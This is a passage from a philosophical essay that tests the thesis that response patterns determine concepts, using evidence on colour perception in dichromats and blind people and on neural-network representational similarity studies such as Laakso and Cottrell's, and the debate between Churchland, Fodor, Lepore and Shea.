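Cohen replies that the problem is what could make one observer right about the chip's colour and the other wrong, not how we could know which is right. He finds it very hard to imagine an answer. Gómez-Torrente agrees that no known physical or physiological fact seems to favour either observer. The thermometers are different, because there is a physical account of what makes a reading correct, even when nobody can check it. We have no comparable account of what would make 503 nm, rather than 507 nm, the true unique green.

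Cohen has the stronger argument about unique green, although an argument from what is hard to imagine can't rule out a fact that nobody has thought of. Step 2 is plausible for unique green because nothing outside the perceivers seems to settle who is right. But for most of the concepts that researchers look for in networks, facts outside the networks do settle which one is right, so the argument gives the response-pattern thesis only limited support. For example, if one classifier's "dog" feature is active for a photograph of a wolf and another's isn't, the animal's species is a good ground for calling one of them mistaken.

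Step 2 is doubtful even for some judgements about colour. A dichromat might pick up a brown jumper and say that it is green. If his responses determined his concept of green, he would be right by his own standard, and his friends would be wrong to correct him. But he would probably accept the correction. *Orthogonal Relations and Color Constancy in Dichromatic Colorblindness* notes that dichromats learn the colour names of familiar objects such as grass and the sky, sometimes without realising that their vision is unusual. Such a person seems to be trying to use "green" for the same things as everyone else. It is therefore easier to describe him as sharing their concept and sometimes misapplying it than as always correctly applying a different one.

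### Other differences between perceivers

Real observers differ in many ways besides their responses, whereas John and Jane, according to step 4, differ in no other relevant way. *NICE*, a paper on how people categorise colours, reports that speakers of the same language vary widely in what they choose as the best example of a colour, and that the source of the variation is unknown. Possible causes include the density of the lens and of the yellow pigment over the central retina, the wavelengths to which the cone pigments are most sensitive, and the ratio of long- to middle-wavelength cones. Hansen adds past visual experience.

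A defender will say that these things matter only because they affect responses. If two people had different lenses but responded alike to every chip, their concepts would be the same. That may be true, but it is very close to the conclusion the argument is supposed to establish. Someone who thinks people's histories help determine their concepts will deny that those histories matter only through present responses. Step 4 gives no reason to abandon that view, and on that view it fails when the histories differ.

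The lens raises a further problem about where the input begins. Suppose that Jane's lens absorbs more short-wavelength light than John's, and that their cones and brains are exactly alike. The same chip then sends different light to their cones. Their response profiles differ if the set of inputs *S* contains chips, but are identical if it contains patterns of light at the cones. In the second case, step 1 is false because Jane and John never received the same input. Whether they share a concept therefore depends on the choice of *S*, although nothing about either of them has changed.

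Using chips has the odd consequence that a person who put on tinted glasses would acquire a new concept of green and get the old one back on taking them off. The shift that Abramov and colleagues found between optical systems would also count as a change of concept. But if *S* contains only patterns at the cones, any variation from the lens and the yellow pigment is irrelevant to the argument, which leaves only variation from the cones and the brain.

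The inference from step 4 to step 5 also has a gap. If John and Jane have different concepts and differ only in their responses, then in at least one case a difference in responses is enough for a difference in concepts. The thesis also requires that two perceivers with the same responses have the same concept, and the case can't show this because John's and Jane's responses differ. To establish it, the defender needs a general premise that nothing apart from responses ever makes a difference to concepts. The case also doesn't show that every difference in responses matters, however small. Two people whose unique greens were 0.1 nm apart might well share the concept.

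### Different receptors, same sorting

A converse version of the argument starts from agreement. Suppose that two people have different cones but sort colour samples in the same way. They share their colour concepts, so the receptors don't matter. They have their responses in common, so the responses must individuate the concepts.

Real eyes come fairly close to this case. Abramov and colleagues note that people differ greatly in their ratios of cone types, and that many, especially women, have more than one variant of the long- or middle-wavelength pigment. Yet colour vision is very similar across the population, and unique yellow falls within a narrow range. They conclude that the cortex must compensate by weighting cone signals differently in different people.

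Abramov and colleagues looked for an effect of the receptors by comparing unique hues with the results of an *anomaloscope* test, in which a person mixes red and green light to match a yellow. The mixture depends directly on the sensitivities of the long- and middle-wavelength cones. It had no significant correlation with any of the unique hues, and R², the share of the variation that it accounted for, ranged from 0.001 to 0.17. But the comparison included no more than 21 men, and the highest value, for unique yellow, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.41, which can easily miss significance in a sample that small. So the result is better evidence that receptors don't determine unique hues than that they have no influence on them.

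Even with perfect data, this version would show only that a particular set of receptors isn't necessary for a concept, not that the right responses are sufficient. Similarly, a concert ticket can be on paper or on a phone, so paper isn't necessary, but a good forgery can look right and open the barrier without being genuine, because the organiser didn't issue it. People who sort colours alike have usually also learned colour words from the same community, and they use colours for the same purposes, such as judging whether fruit is ripe. Any of this could contribute to their sharing a concept.

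The converse version also gives little support for its step from sorting alike to sharing a concept. If the only support is the principle that matching responses imply matching contents, the argument assumes half of the thesis.

### Colour concepts in people born blind

People blind from birth are a more extreme case, since they have never sorted samples by sight. The philosopher John Locke thought that such a person couldn't understand colour words. *Aligning sensations* quotes his story of a studious blind man who announced that he finally knew what scarlet was, and said it was "like the sound of a trumpet."

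Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, tested how much people can understand without sight. Barratt (2021), in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, describes the three experiments, which had 20 participants blind from birth and 19 sighted ones. Participants first gave a common colour for each of 54 objects and judged whether two objects of the same kind would probably be the same colour. Only half of the blind participants said that bananas were yellow, while nearly all the sighted ones did. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to match in colour, and thought two books less likely to match.

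They might have learned these facts one at a time, so the second experiment used invented objects. Participants imagined an unknown civilisation on a remote island, with objects such as a green gem that was a source of power. They estimated how likely the next object of the same kind was to have the same colour. The two groups again drew similar distinctions between natural objects, artificial objects whose colour had a function, and artificial objects whose colour had none.

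In the third experiment, participants explained why things have the colours they do. About half of each group attributed functional colours, such as a stop sign's, to convention, and a quarter said that the colour made the object easier to see. The groups differed more on objects whose colour has no function. One group gave aesthetic choice as the reason in 64% of its answers, and the other in 44%. With about 20 people in each group, the study could easily have missed moderate differences. It still makes Locke's view hard to maintain, because on that view his blind man would have no basis for distinguishing a new kind of gem from a new kind of household tool.

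The study poses a problem for the response-pattern thesis if *S* contains only coloured samples. A person who has never had any sight responds to none of them, so his concepts of red and green would have the same response profile and, by the thesis, the same content. But *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green.

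The obvious repair is to add verbal descriptions to *S*, just as Carnap gave his robot an organ for reading them. Blind and sighted people would then respond similarly to much of *S* and differently to the rest. If the match has to be exact, they still have different concepts. If a partial match is enough, the thesis doesn't specify how to weigh answers about bananas against answers about why stop signs are red.

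Evidence about colour knowledge supports the converse version. People seem to need neither particular receptors nor a particular part of the brain for much of what they know about colour. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes an experiment in which sighted and blind people judged the similarity of colour words while in a brain scanner. A region of the visual cortex encoded colour similarity in the sighted participants, while regions associated with language did so in the blind participants.

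But people can understand colour similarly without having identical colour concepts. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* cites an earlier study in which most of the blind participants named the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately, yet they didn't use colour when sorting them into groups. Sighted and blind people can evidently give the same answer to "What colour is a lemon?" but use the information differently.

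### Aligning colours without labels

In the studies of unique green, researchers show everyone the same light and compare the answers. In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) wanted to compare people's colour experiences without assuming that one person's experience of a red sample corresponds to another's experience of the same sample. They used only the similarities among colours, so their study tests relational profiles.

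For example, suppose one group judges red and orange to be 1 apart, orange and green 4 apart, and red and green 5 apart. The other group judges three unlabelled colours to have the distances X–Y = 4, Y–Z = 1 and X–Z = 5. The only assignment that preserves all the distances is X = green, Y = orange and Z = red, so the colours can be matched from the distances alone.

The study used 93 colours, with 426 participants who had typical colour vision and 257 who were colour-blind, mostly of the red-green kind. Each judged how different the colours in a random selection of pairs were. The researchers pooled the judgements of 128 people at a time and placed the 93 colours as points in a space, so that the distances between points reproduced the judgements. For two groups with distances D and D′, the method then looks for the assignment Γ that minimises

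Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl

where the sum runs over all pairs of colours *i* and *j* in one group and *k* and *l* in the other. Γ_ik is the weight that the method gives to matching colour *i* with colour *k*. The sum is small when matched pairs are about equally far apart in both groups. Only after finding the best assignment did the researchers check whether it matched each colour with itself.

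They repeated this with 20 random pairs of groups for each comparison. The table gives the average share of colours for which the correct colour was the likeliest match, or among the five likeliest, together with the correlation between the distances in one illustrative pair of groups:

| Groups compared | Likeliest match | Among the five likeliest | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 94% | 0.88 |
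| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 95% | 0.91 |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 11.7% | 0.66 |
| Chance | 1.1% | 5.4% | – |

The alignment worked within each population but almost completely failed between them. The correlation of 0.66 might suggest fair agreement, but it is calculated with the colours already matched by label, red with red. In simulations with correlations of about 0.7, Kawakita and colleagues found that alignment without labels ranged from nearly perfect to no better than chance. They think it failed here because reds and greens lie close together for colour-blind people, while much of the remaining structure is similar.

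On the relational version of the response-pattern thesis, typical and colour-blind people therefore have different concepts of red. That fits the argument from John and Jane, since different receptors produce different responses. It fits less well with research on blindness, which suggests that people who see no colours at all share much of the ordinary understanding of colour. It would be strange if people who confuse some reds with some greens didn't share it too. The conflict disappears if similarity judgements and causal explanations draw on different parts of what a person knows about red, but then neither kind of response alone settles whether two people have the same concept.

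A strict relational thesis also has trouble within a single population. Two groups of people with typical vision matched on only about half of the colours, so a standard that requires an exact match would count their colour concepts as different. Some of the mismatch is surely noise, because each participant judged at most 162 of the 4,371 possible colour pairs.

According to IAI's *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, *New Scientist* called the research the strongest evidence yet that people share the same subjective experiences of colour. Kawakita and colleagues claim less, treating matching structure as necessary but not sufficient for having the same experiences. They give the example of large language models, which they found in an earlier study could produce colour similarities that aligned with those of people with typical vision. They don't conclude from this that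 the models have human colour experiences.

The example is less decisive for concepts than for experiences. A language model that learned about colour from text is in some ways like a person blind from birth, and Kim and colleagues' results make it plausible that language can convey much of a colour concept. Someone who accepts the relational thesis about concepts could therefore say that the model shares our concept of red even though it has never seen anything red. An opponent would need a case in which the structures match but the concepts clearly differ to refute this.

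The study also does not show whether John and Jane match, because pooling data from 128 people averages out the individual differences that the argument started from. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that a reliable comparison of two individuals would take more than 4,000 judgements from each. According to the University of Tokyo's announcement, the team plans to make such comparisons next.

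## Networks with different sensors and the same training

People have different eyes but probably learn colour words in much the same way. We can't raise the same person twice with different eyes to find out how much the eyes matter, but we can easily run this kind of experiment with artificial networks. In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) trained networks to name colours from inputs in four encodings, which they compared to the senses of different "species". They then measured how similar the networks' internal responses had become. They wanted to settle a dispute among philosophers about whether networks with different units can have the same concepts.

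### State-space semantics

The philosopher Paul Churchland holds that the content of a network's response depends on the response's position in activation space. On this view, the whole pattern of activation across a layer carries the content, rather than a single unit, and the network represents two inputs as similar if their points in that space are close together. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, the view's main critics, call it *state-space semantics*. Laakso and Cottrell see much in its favour. For example, it would explain why people largely agree about which things are similar, and why they recognise a word faster just after a related one.

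At first, Churchland located points by their values on the axes of the space. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, reproduces one of Churchland's early examples, a colour space in which each axis stands for a range of wavelengths. A point's content is then the combination of its values on all the axes.

In *Holism* (1992), Fodor and Lepore argued that two people, or two networks, have the same space only if its axes stand for the same properties. But explaining when two axes stand for the same property means explaining when two things have the same content, which is what the theory was supposed to do. The number of axes may also differ, since one network can have three *hidden units* (units between the input and the output) and another ten.

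Fodor and Lepore also objected that the theory makes content holistic. If a point gets its content from its relations to all the other points, what someone means by "That's a dog" depends on what he means by "That's a lightbulb". They thought this would make communication impossible, since no two people have all the same thoughts.

Laakso and Cottrell accept that a point's content depends on its relations to other points, but deny that this prevents comparison between spaces. They propose that points in two spaces represent the same thing if and only if they have the same distances to the other points in their own space. The comparison therefore doesn't depend on what the axes mean or how many there are. This is the relational version of the response-pattern thesis, applied to a layer's responses to individual stimuli. Churchland adopted a form of it in 1998.

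### Correlating distances

To compare two networks, Laakso and Cottrell present the same stimuli to both and record the hidden units' activations for each stimulus. Within each network, they calculate the distance between every pair of responses. They then correlate the two lists of distances.

Suppose that network A has two hidden units, network B has three, and both receive three colour samples:

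| Sample | Hidden response in A | Hidden response in B |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (0, 0) | (4, 0, 2) |
| Yellow | (3, 0) | (6, 2, 3) |
| Blue | (0, 4) | (0, 4, 0) |

The distance between two responses is the square root of the summed squares of their differences. For red and yellow in network B, the differences are 2, 2 and 1, so the distance is √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3. The full lists are:

| Pair | Distance in A | Distance in B |
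|---|---|---|
| Red–yellow | 3 | 3 |
| Red–blue | 4 | 6 |
| Yellow–blue | 5 | 7 |

The mean distance is 4 in A and 5.33 in B. Subtracting the means leaves −1, 0 and 1 for A, and −2.33, 0.67 and 1.67 for B. The products of these deviations add up to 4. The squares add up to 2 for A and 8.67 for B, so the correlation is

r = 4 / √(2 × 8.67) ≈ 0.96

The two networks therefore arrange the colours in nearly the same way, although no unit in A corresponds to any particular unit in B. Shifting, rotating or reflecting all the points in one network together would not change the distances between them, and doubling those distances would not change their correlation with the other network's distances.

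With *m* stimuli there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so the 627 samples in the experiments give 196,251 distances per network. The method matches each stimulus with itself across networks from the start, unlike Kawakita and colleagues' alignment.

Neuroscientists now use a later form of this measure, representational similarity analysis. For each of two systems, they put the dissimilarities between all pairs of responses into a matrix, then correlate the two matrices. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) presents the method as a way to relate brain recordings, behaviour and computational models when it is unclear which unit of a model corresponds to which recording channel. *Representational geometry* points out that the method also makes it easy to compare two people, or two species, without matching their neurons. Kriegeskorte (2015), in *Introduction to representational similarity analysis*,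 lists a later paper by Laakso and Cottrell among the method's sources. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that the method's scores can lead to wrong inferences about mechanism.

### Four encodings of 627 colours

The samples came from a database of spectrophotometer readings, which record how strongly a coloured surface reflects light at each wavelength. Each sample had 61 readings, taken every 5 nm from 400 to 700 nm, and one of five labels: red, yellow, green, blue or purple. For the first experiment, Laakso and Cottrell kept 12 of the readings, converted them to whole numbers from 0 to 255, and encoded the samples in four ways:

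| Encoding | Input units | What the network receives |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 12 | Each reading as a number between 0 and 1 |
| Binary | 96 | Each reading as eight binary digits |
| Gaussian | 60 | Each reading as a bump of activity across five units |
| Sequential | 3 | The three digits of the sample's number in the list, from 001 to 627 |

The sequential encoding contains no readings. A network could still learn from it because the list was ordered by colour, with 115 reds first, then 120 yellows, and so on. However, the similarity between two samples' digits was an unreliable guide to how close they were in the list. Samples 458 and 459 differ by 0.1 on one unit, but between 459 and 460 the last digit drops from 0.9 to 0. Samples 245 and 345 are a hundred places apart, but their encodings are as close as those of neighbouring samples 244 and 245.

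For each encoding, Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks from different random starting weights. Each network had three hidden units and five output units, one for each colour. They used *backpropagation*, a method that compares the output with the correct label and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. They trained the networks on 523 samples and held out the other 104 to decide when to stop. Training lasted at most 10,000 passes through the data, but ended earlier if the error on the held-out samples reached a low and then did not improve for as many passes as it had taken to get there. The researchers then used the best weights from each run to record the hidden responses to the samples, and correlated the distances between those responses across networks.

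The second experiment varied the number of hidden units from 1 to 10. It used only the real encoding, now with all 61 readings, and a variation on the sequential encoding. Training ran for at least 500 passes and stopped once the held-out error had gone 50 passes without improving. Laakso and Cottrell trained ten more five-unit networks on each encoding to check the effect of the starting weights.

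### How far the networks agreed

Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. The others gave these results:

| Networks compared | Correlation of distances |
|---|---|
| First experiment, same encoding | above 0.87 |
| First experiment, between real, binary and Gaussian | above 0.8 |
| First experiment, sequential with the other three | somewhat lower |
| Second experiment, same encoding, 3 to 10 hidden units | 0.934 on average for each encoding |
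| Second experiment, real encoding, ten networks with 5 hidden units | 0.929 on average |
| Second experiment, sequential encoding, ten networks with 5 hidden units | 0.944 on average |
| Second experiment, real with sequential | about 0.3 |

Among networks with the same encoding, neither the random starting weights nor the number of hidden units made much difference to how a network arranged the colours. In the second experiment, the distances between hidden responses correlated only weakly with the distances between inputs, averaging 0.23 for the real encoding and 0.33 for the sequential one, so the networks weren't simply copying the arrangement from the input. Laakso and Cottrell conclude that individuals with different "sensory systems" can represent things similarly if they categorise their inputs in the same way.

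That conclusion depends on the comparisons between encodings, which are less impressive. The distances between samples in the real and Gaussian encodings had a correlation of nearly 1, although Laakso and Cottrell had expected the encodings to differ considerably as inputs. The binary encoding had a lower correlation with both, about 0.6, because neighbouring numbers can have very different binary digits. For example, all eight input units change when a reading goes from 127 (01111111) to 128 (10000000).

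These three encodings are also a poor analogy for different eyes, because they contain the same 12 readings in different notations, with practically nothing lost between them. A dichromat's eyes, by contrast, miss some differences that other people's eyes pick up. It isn't surprising that two networks end up with similar arrangements when they receive nearly the same information about the same samples and have to give the same answers.

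The sequential encoding is a better test, because its distances had almost no correlation with those in the other three encodings. In the first experiment, the hidden layers of networks using it still agreed fairly well with those of the other networks, which the similarity of the inputs can't explain. But in the second experiment, the correlation between the real and sequential networks was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell think this was most likely due to the shorter training.

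There is some reason to believe them, because sharp groups of colours would produce a higher figure by themselves. With five groups of about equal size, roughly a fifth of all pairs consist of two samples of the same colour. Imagine two networks that both shrink each colour to a single point but arrange the five points in unrelated ways. If the distances between different colours have a standard deviation of 30% of their mean, the expected correlation is

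0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3²) ≈ 0.69

Most of the agreement between the two lists comes simply from their having zeros in the same places. So a correlation of 0.3 suggests that at least one set of networks had not formed such sharp groups, as one would expect if training had stopped too early.

However, networks with the same encoding correlated at about 0.93 after the same short training. Even if training stopped too early, these networks had reached much the same arrangement, which depended on the encoding. Laakso and Cottrell had also changed both encodings since the first experiment, and they don't report training the networks for longer to check whether the correlation would rise. Their explanation for the only pair of encodings in the second experiment is plausible but untested.

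The calculation also makes the correlations above 0.8 harder to interpret. They are higher than 0.69, so the networks' responses probably matched in more than which samples they grouped together, for instance in whether red was closer to yellow than to blue. But much of the correlation could come from the shared labels, and a single figure for all the pairs can't show how much.

### Neural spaces and semantic spaces

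Churchland took the study, which he knew from an unpublished manuscript, as "a decisive answer" to Fodor and Lepore. Shea's *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003) describes how the study led Churchland to revise his theory. In the 1998 version, a point gets its content from its causal relations to stable, objective features of the environment and its position relative to all the other contentful points, and no longer from its position relative to the axes.

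Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, reply that Churchland has confused two kinds of space. The axes of a *semantic space* stand for properties, such as the width of a nose in a space of faces, and placing a face on that axis represents its nose as having a certain width. The axes of a *neural space* stand for neurons, and a position on an axis shows how active that neuron is. Fodor and Lepore had asked how two minds could have similar concepts if their semantic spaces differed. They think Churchland instead answered how two brains can be in similar states if they have different numbers of neurons. That question, they add, has nothing in particular to do with meaning, and resembles the question of how jets and diesels can both be engines.

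Churchland therefore needs an argument that similar neural states have similar contents. Physicalism, the view that mental states are physical, doesn't provide one. If two brains are in exactly the same type of state, a physicalist may have to say that their thoughts have the same content. But that doesn't imply that states in brains of different sizes have similar contents just because they occupy corresponding positions.

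This objection is sound but limited. Laakso and Cottrell derive their criterion from Churchland's theory. If distances in activation space capture content, as the theory holds, then matching distances mean matching contents. Their experiments show that one can measure this match between layers of different sizes, which Fodor and Lepore had seemed to rule out. But the measurements would have been the same if content depended on something else, so they are not evidence for the theory.

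Fodor and Lepore go further and argue that concepts with matching positions can have different contents. Suppose one person's semantic space has only three dimensions: hard–soft, black–white and heavy–light. Another person has the same three dimensions and gives rocks the same position on them. But this person also has a dimension for how animate things are, and believes that rocks are more animate than turtles. It would be strange to say that the two have similar concepts of a rock.

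The example is a problem for a passage in which Churchland compares spaces of different sizes by finding a smaller space inside the larger one. It is less of a problem for Laakso and Cottrell, because they calculate distances over all the dimensions. If rocks and turtles are 2 apart on the three shared dimensions and 4 apart on animacy, the second person's distance is √(4 + 16), or about 4.5, instead of 2. This would lower the correlation between the two people's distances, as it should.

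Fodor and Lepore then apply the argument to brain states. If a group of neurons whose activity makes an animal flee were put into a larger brain with the group's internal connections intact, the same activity might have another function, or none, depending on which other neurons the group connects to. This is harder for a theory of distances to accommodate, because the distances within the group depend only on the neurons' responses, not on what those responses cause, and so would not change.

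They also raise a problem for the causal part of Churchland's revised theory. If an axis or a point can represent redness because of its causal relations to red things, why can't a representation of dogs get its content directly from its causal relations to dogs? Its position relative to other points would then be unnecessary.

Fodor and Lepore think that a theory of meaning needs sameness of content, so even a correct measure of similarity would not satisfy them. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but a theory that assigns "is dead" a range of similar properties will make "Nixon is dead" true before he dies. Similarity is also always similarity in some respect. A landscape with a tiger in it may be very similar to the same landscape without one, but an animal needs concepts that distinguish them. A correlation of 0.8 between two networks doesn't show which distinctions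 they share.

### Clusters as vehicles

Shea's proposal in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems* (2007) would restore sameness between the networks. After training, the hidden responses in many networks fall into fairly distinct clusters, and he takes these clusters to be the vehicles of content.

The proposal uses clusters because the next layer takes weighted sums of the hidden activations. Points that are close together produce similar sums, so the rest of the network treats their inputs much alike. On the stronger version of the proposal, all the points in a cluster count as one vehicle, just as a computer may treat every voltage between 0 and 1.4 volts as a 0. Two networks can then have the same vehicles even if their weights and numbers of units differ.

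Clusters also help explain how a network can handle inputs that were not in its training data. Shea observes that the responses to new samples often fall into existing clusters. If this leads to the right outputs, the new samples presumably share some relevant property with the training samples in the same cluster. The cluster represents that property, which more exactly is the one that is common to its samples, distinguishes them from the samples in other clusters, and bears causally or constitutively on the properties that the outputs represent.

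The last condition is meant to exclude contrived properties. All the samples in a cluster of reds are also "red or blue or green or yellow", but Shea argues that such a disjunction doesn't enter into causal laws, so it can't be the content. He leaves open which properties do, as a question for metaphysics.

A cluster can represent a category that isn't one of the labels. NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text, had an output for each speech sound, but its hidden responses also divided into vowels and consonants. Another network, trained to answer questions about family relationships, became sensitive to people's ages and nationalities, although neither was in its input.

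On this theory, networks with different numbers of hidden units can have the same contents, which answers Fodor and Lepore's original challenge. For example, a layer of three units and a layer of ten can each have a cluster for red samples, and the two clusters can have exactly the same content. Shea agrees with Fodor and Lepore that it makes no sense to call contents similar if they can never be the same, but he sees no reason why a theory of this kind should rule that out.

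Churchland thinks a cluster's position relative to the others helps determine its content. Shea thinks distances determine which points belong to the same cluster, but that the distances between clusters do not contribute to what the clusters represent. He therefore thinks that when two networks have clusters and were trained on the same task, a high score on Laakso and Cottrell's test is sufficient but not necessary for sameness of content. The two imaginary networks with unrelated arrangements of five colours would have the same contents according to Shea, but not according to Churchland.

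Townsend found something like this case in networks that recognise faces. The distances between the categories for different people could vary from one network to another, even when the networks classified the faces accurately. In similar tests on a wide range of colour networks, the arrangement of categories was consistent and matched the structure of human colour judgements. Townsend takes the colour results as support for theories like Churchland's. But the face results are awkward for such theories, because they imply that two networks represent the same person differently even though both identify him correctly. Shea's account avoids this implication, provided that both networks have a cluster for him.

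Shea's account uses responses to find the vehicles, but it isn't a version of the response-pattern thesis, because a cluster's content depends partly on what the outputs represent. In networks like these, the outputs represent whatever the person who trained the network intended. Two networks trained for different purposes could therefore have hidden layers that respond identically but differ in content.

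### The same five labels

Differences of that kind could not arise in Laakso and Cottrell's experiments, because they gave every network the same label for the same colour sample. They wanted to know how similar the internal representations of different "species" would be if the networks all agreed on the labels. Because the output units take weighted sums of the hidden activations, training tends to give samples with the same label similar hidden activations, however the inputs are encoded. The shared labels are the most obvious explanation for why the sequential networks agreed with the others in the first experiment, since their inputs had almost nothing in common.

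Shea's claim that a high score is sufficient relies on this feature of the design. If two networks give the same outputs for the same samples and form the same clusters, he sees nothing else that could give those clusters different contents. The neurons that make one animal flee but do something else in a larger brain would fail this condition, because their activity leads to different outputs.

John and Jane would fail it too, because they disagree about the chip. Laakso and Cottrell reproduced the difference between John's and Jane's senses but not their disagreement, because they trained every network to give the same sample the same name.

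## Networks with the same sensors and different training

Laakso and Cottrell changed the networks' sensors and kept the labels fixed. One can also do the reverse and give two networks identical sensors but different training labels or samples. The argument that John and Jane have different concepts does not apply to these networks, even if their responses differ as much as John's and Jane's do. That argument rests on the assumption that nothing relevant differs between John and Jane except their responses, but these networks also differ in their training, which caused the difference in their responses.

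### Four colour chips

Suppose four evenly spaced colour chips run from green (chip 1) to blue (chip 4). Network A learned from a teacher who called chips 1 and 2 green and chips 3 and 4 blue, and its "green" feature is active on chips 1 and 2. Network B's "green" feature is active on chips 1, 2 and 3. B could have ended up this way for several reasons.

B may have a coarse sensor that gives the same reading for chips 2 and 3. B's teacher used the same labels as A's, so that reading came with the label "green" for chip 2 and "blue" for chip 3. If chip 2 appeared 60 times in training and chip 3 appeared 40 times, the best estimate for the reading is a 60% chance of green, and the feature becomes active on both chips.

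Alternatively, B may have a sensor as good as A's but a teacher who called chip 3 green. Or B may have the same sensor and teacher as A but no examples of chip 3 in its training data. Chip 3 is equally close to chip 2, the nearest green, and chip 4, the nearest blue, so the labels don't determine which side of chip 3 the boundary falls on. The random starting weights could determine it.

| B's history | Chips that activate its "green" feature | Natural verdict on its concept |
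|---|---|---|
| Coarse sensor | 1, 2, 3 | Same as A's, with poorer discrimination |
| Teacher called chip 3 green | 1, 2, 3 | Different from A's |
| No chip 3 in training | 1, 2, 3 | Open |

These verdicts rest partly on what would happen with more training. If engineers gave the coarse-sensor network a better sensor and continued with the same labels, its feature would stop responding to chip 3. In the network whose teacher calls chip 3 green, more training would only strengthen the response. Where the training data had no chip 3, one could say either that B is wrong about it, because the teacher would have called it blue, or that B learned a slightly wider concept that fits every example it received.

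If the verdicts are right, having the same response profile is neither necessary nor sufficient for having the same content, so both halves of the response-pattern thesis fail. A and the coarse-sensor network have the same content despite their different profiles, while the coarse-sensor network has the same profile as the network with the unusual teacher but different content.

A defender of the thesis can reject the verdicts and say that all three versions of B share one concept, which differs from A's. This is consistent, but it means that the coarse-sensor network is right about chip 3 by its own standard, even though its training labels call that chip blue. The defender has to deny that those labels set the standard. This was easy to accept for unique green, because nobody had taught John or Jane which chip was pure green, but it is harder to accept for a network that was taught with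 labels.

The case for saying that the networks have different concepts is strongest when their teachers used "green" for different things. But then the reason for saying so is the teachers' usage, and the networks' responses are only a sign of it.

### Evidence, thresholds and base rates

Exact activations can match even when the reasons for them are quite different, so a defender can't always use them to separate the cases. They can show some differences that the table leaves out, since it records only whether the feature is active. For example, the coarse-sensor network has to give chips 2 and 3 the same activation, but a network with a better sensor doesn't.

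Suppose the lighting varies, so a reading only makes it more or less likely that a sample is green. Let the feature's activation be the natural logarithm of the odds that the sample is green. It is 0 when green and blue are equally likely, and the feature counts as active above 0. In A's training data, greens and blues were equally common. B had the same sensor and a teacher who used the labels the same way, but its training data contained 7.4 greens for every blue. By Bayes' theorem, this *base rate* multiplies the odds by 7.4, which adds about 2 to every activation. A third network, C, was trained on equal numbers of greens and blues, but its teacher drew the boundary one chip further towards blue.

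| Reading typical of | A | B, with more greens | C, with a different boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Chip 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Chip 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chip 4 | −3 | −1 | −1 |

A's activations fall by 2 from each chip to the next, so moving the boundary by one chip also adds 2 to the activation for every chip. B and C therefore have exactly the same response profile. Yet B estimates the same property as A, while C has learned to apply "green" to more colours. B gives a reading typical of chip 3 a 73% chance of being green, where A gives it 27%, and each estimate is correct for the data that the network learned from.

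The defender could use a looser version of the thesis that ignores constant shifts, as Pearson correlation does. A and B would then have the same content, which seems right, but so would A and C. This version would suit someone who thinks C also has A's concept and only draws the line elsewhere, as Gómez-Torrente says of people who disagree about which water is hot. But that view is hard to extend to a case where the teacher moves the line so far that every blue counts as green.

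Thresholds can have a similar effect. If training penalises a missed green three times as heavily as a false alarm, the feature should become active whenever the chance of green is above 25%, rather than 50%. It would then be active for a reading typical of chip 3, for which A's estimate is 27%, even though neither the estimate nor the labels have changed.

Networks can also rely on different evidence. If most of the greens in one network's training data were glossy, its feature may respond partly to gloss, in which case it will respond differently from A's to a glossy blue chip. This difference alone doesn't show that the networks have different concepts. If one doctor diagnoses measles from the rash and another from a blood test, they will disagree about some patients, but both are talking about measles.

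### What follows from a difference in responses

What one can infer from two networks' responses therefore depends on how the networks differ:

| | Same training | Different training |
|---|---|---|
| **Same sensors** | The responses should match. If they don't, something else differs, such as the networks' design. | A difference may come from labels, samples, base rates, penalties or starting weights. It is good evidence of different concepts only if it comes from different labels for the same samples or from a different task. |
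| **Different sensors** | A difference may be only poorer discrimination. A match suggests that the concept doesn't require a particular sensor. | Neither a difference nor a match shows much until one knows what the sensors and the training each contributed. |

Most comparisons between people involve differences in both sensors and training. Two people differ in their eyes and in what they have seen and been told, so if they respond differently in an experiment, researchers can't attribute the difference to either cause without further evidence.

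Townsend varied the training while keeping the inputs the same. He used the 627 colour samples from Laakso and Cottrell's study, with 61 readings for each, and trained separate groups of networks to classify their hue, their lightness or their saturation (how intense the colour is). He also repeated this with 1,269 samples and 421 readings each. The table gives the average correlation between the distances in the networks' hidden layers:

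| Networks compared | 627 samples | 1,269 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Hue with hue | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Lightness with lightness | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Saturation with saturation | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Hue with lightness | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Hue with saturation | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Lightness with saturation | 0.33 | 0.37 |

Identical sensors don't guarantee similar responses. The hue and lightness networks don't share their concepts, since one sorts samples into colours such as red and blue and the other sorts them by how light they are. This is clear from the labels, and the correlation adds little. The figure of 0.57 alone doesn't show whether the hue and saturation networks learned different properties or the same property from different examples.

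### The collateral information challenge

These networks learned different tasks, but a harder problem arises when two systems have learned about the same thing and know different facts about it. Fodor and Lepore raised this problem against Churchland's state-space semantics. They use the term *collateral information* for what someone happens to know or believe about dogs that isn't part of what "dog" means. If all of this information affects where the concept of a dog lies in the state space, hardly any two people will have the concept in the same place.

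In one of their examples, two people's concepts of Nebraska are alike except that the first person thinks Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara and the second has never heard of Guadalajara. Only the first person's space has a dimension for nearness to Guadalajara. Few people would say that this belief gives the first person a different concept of Nebraska, but Churchland's theory has no rule for excluding that dimension.

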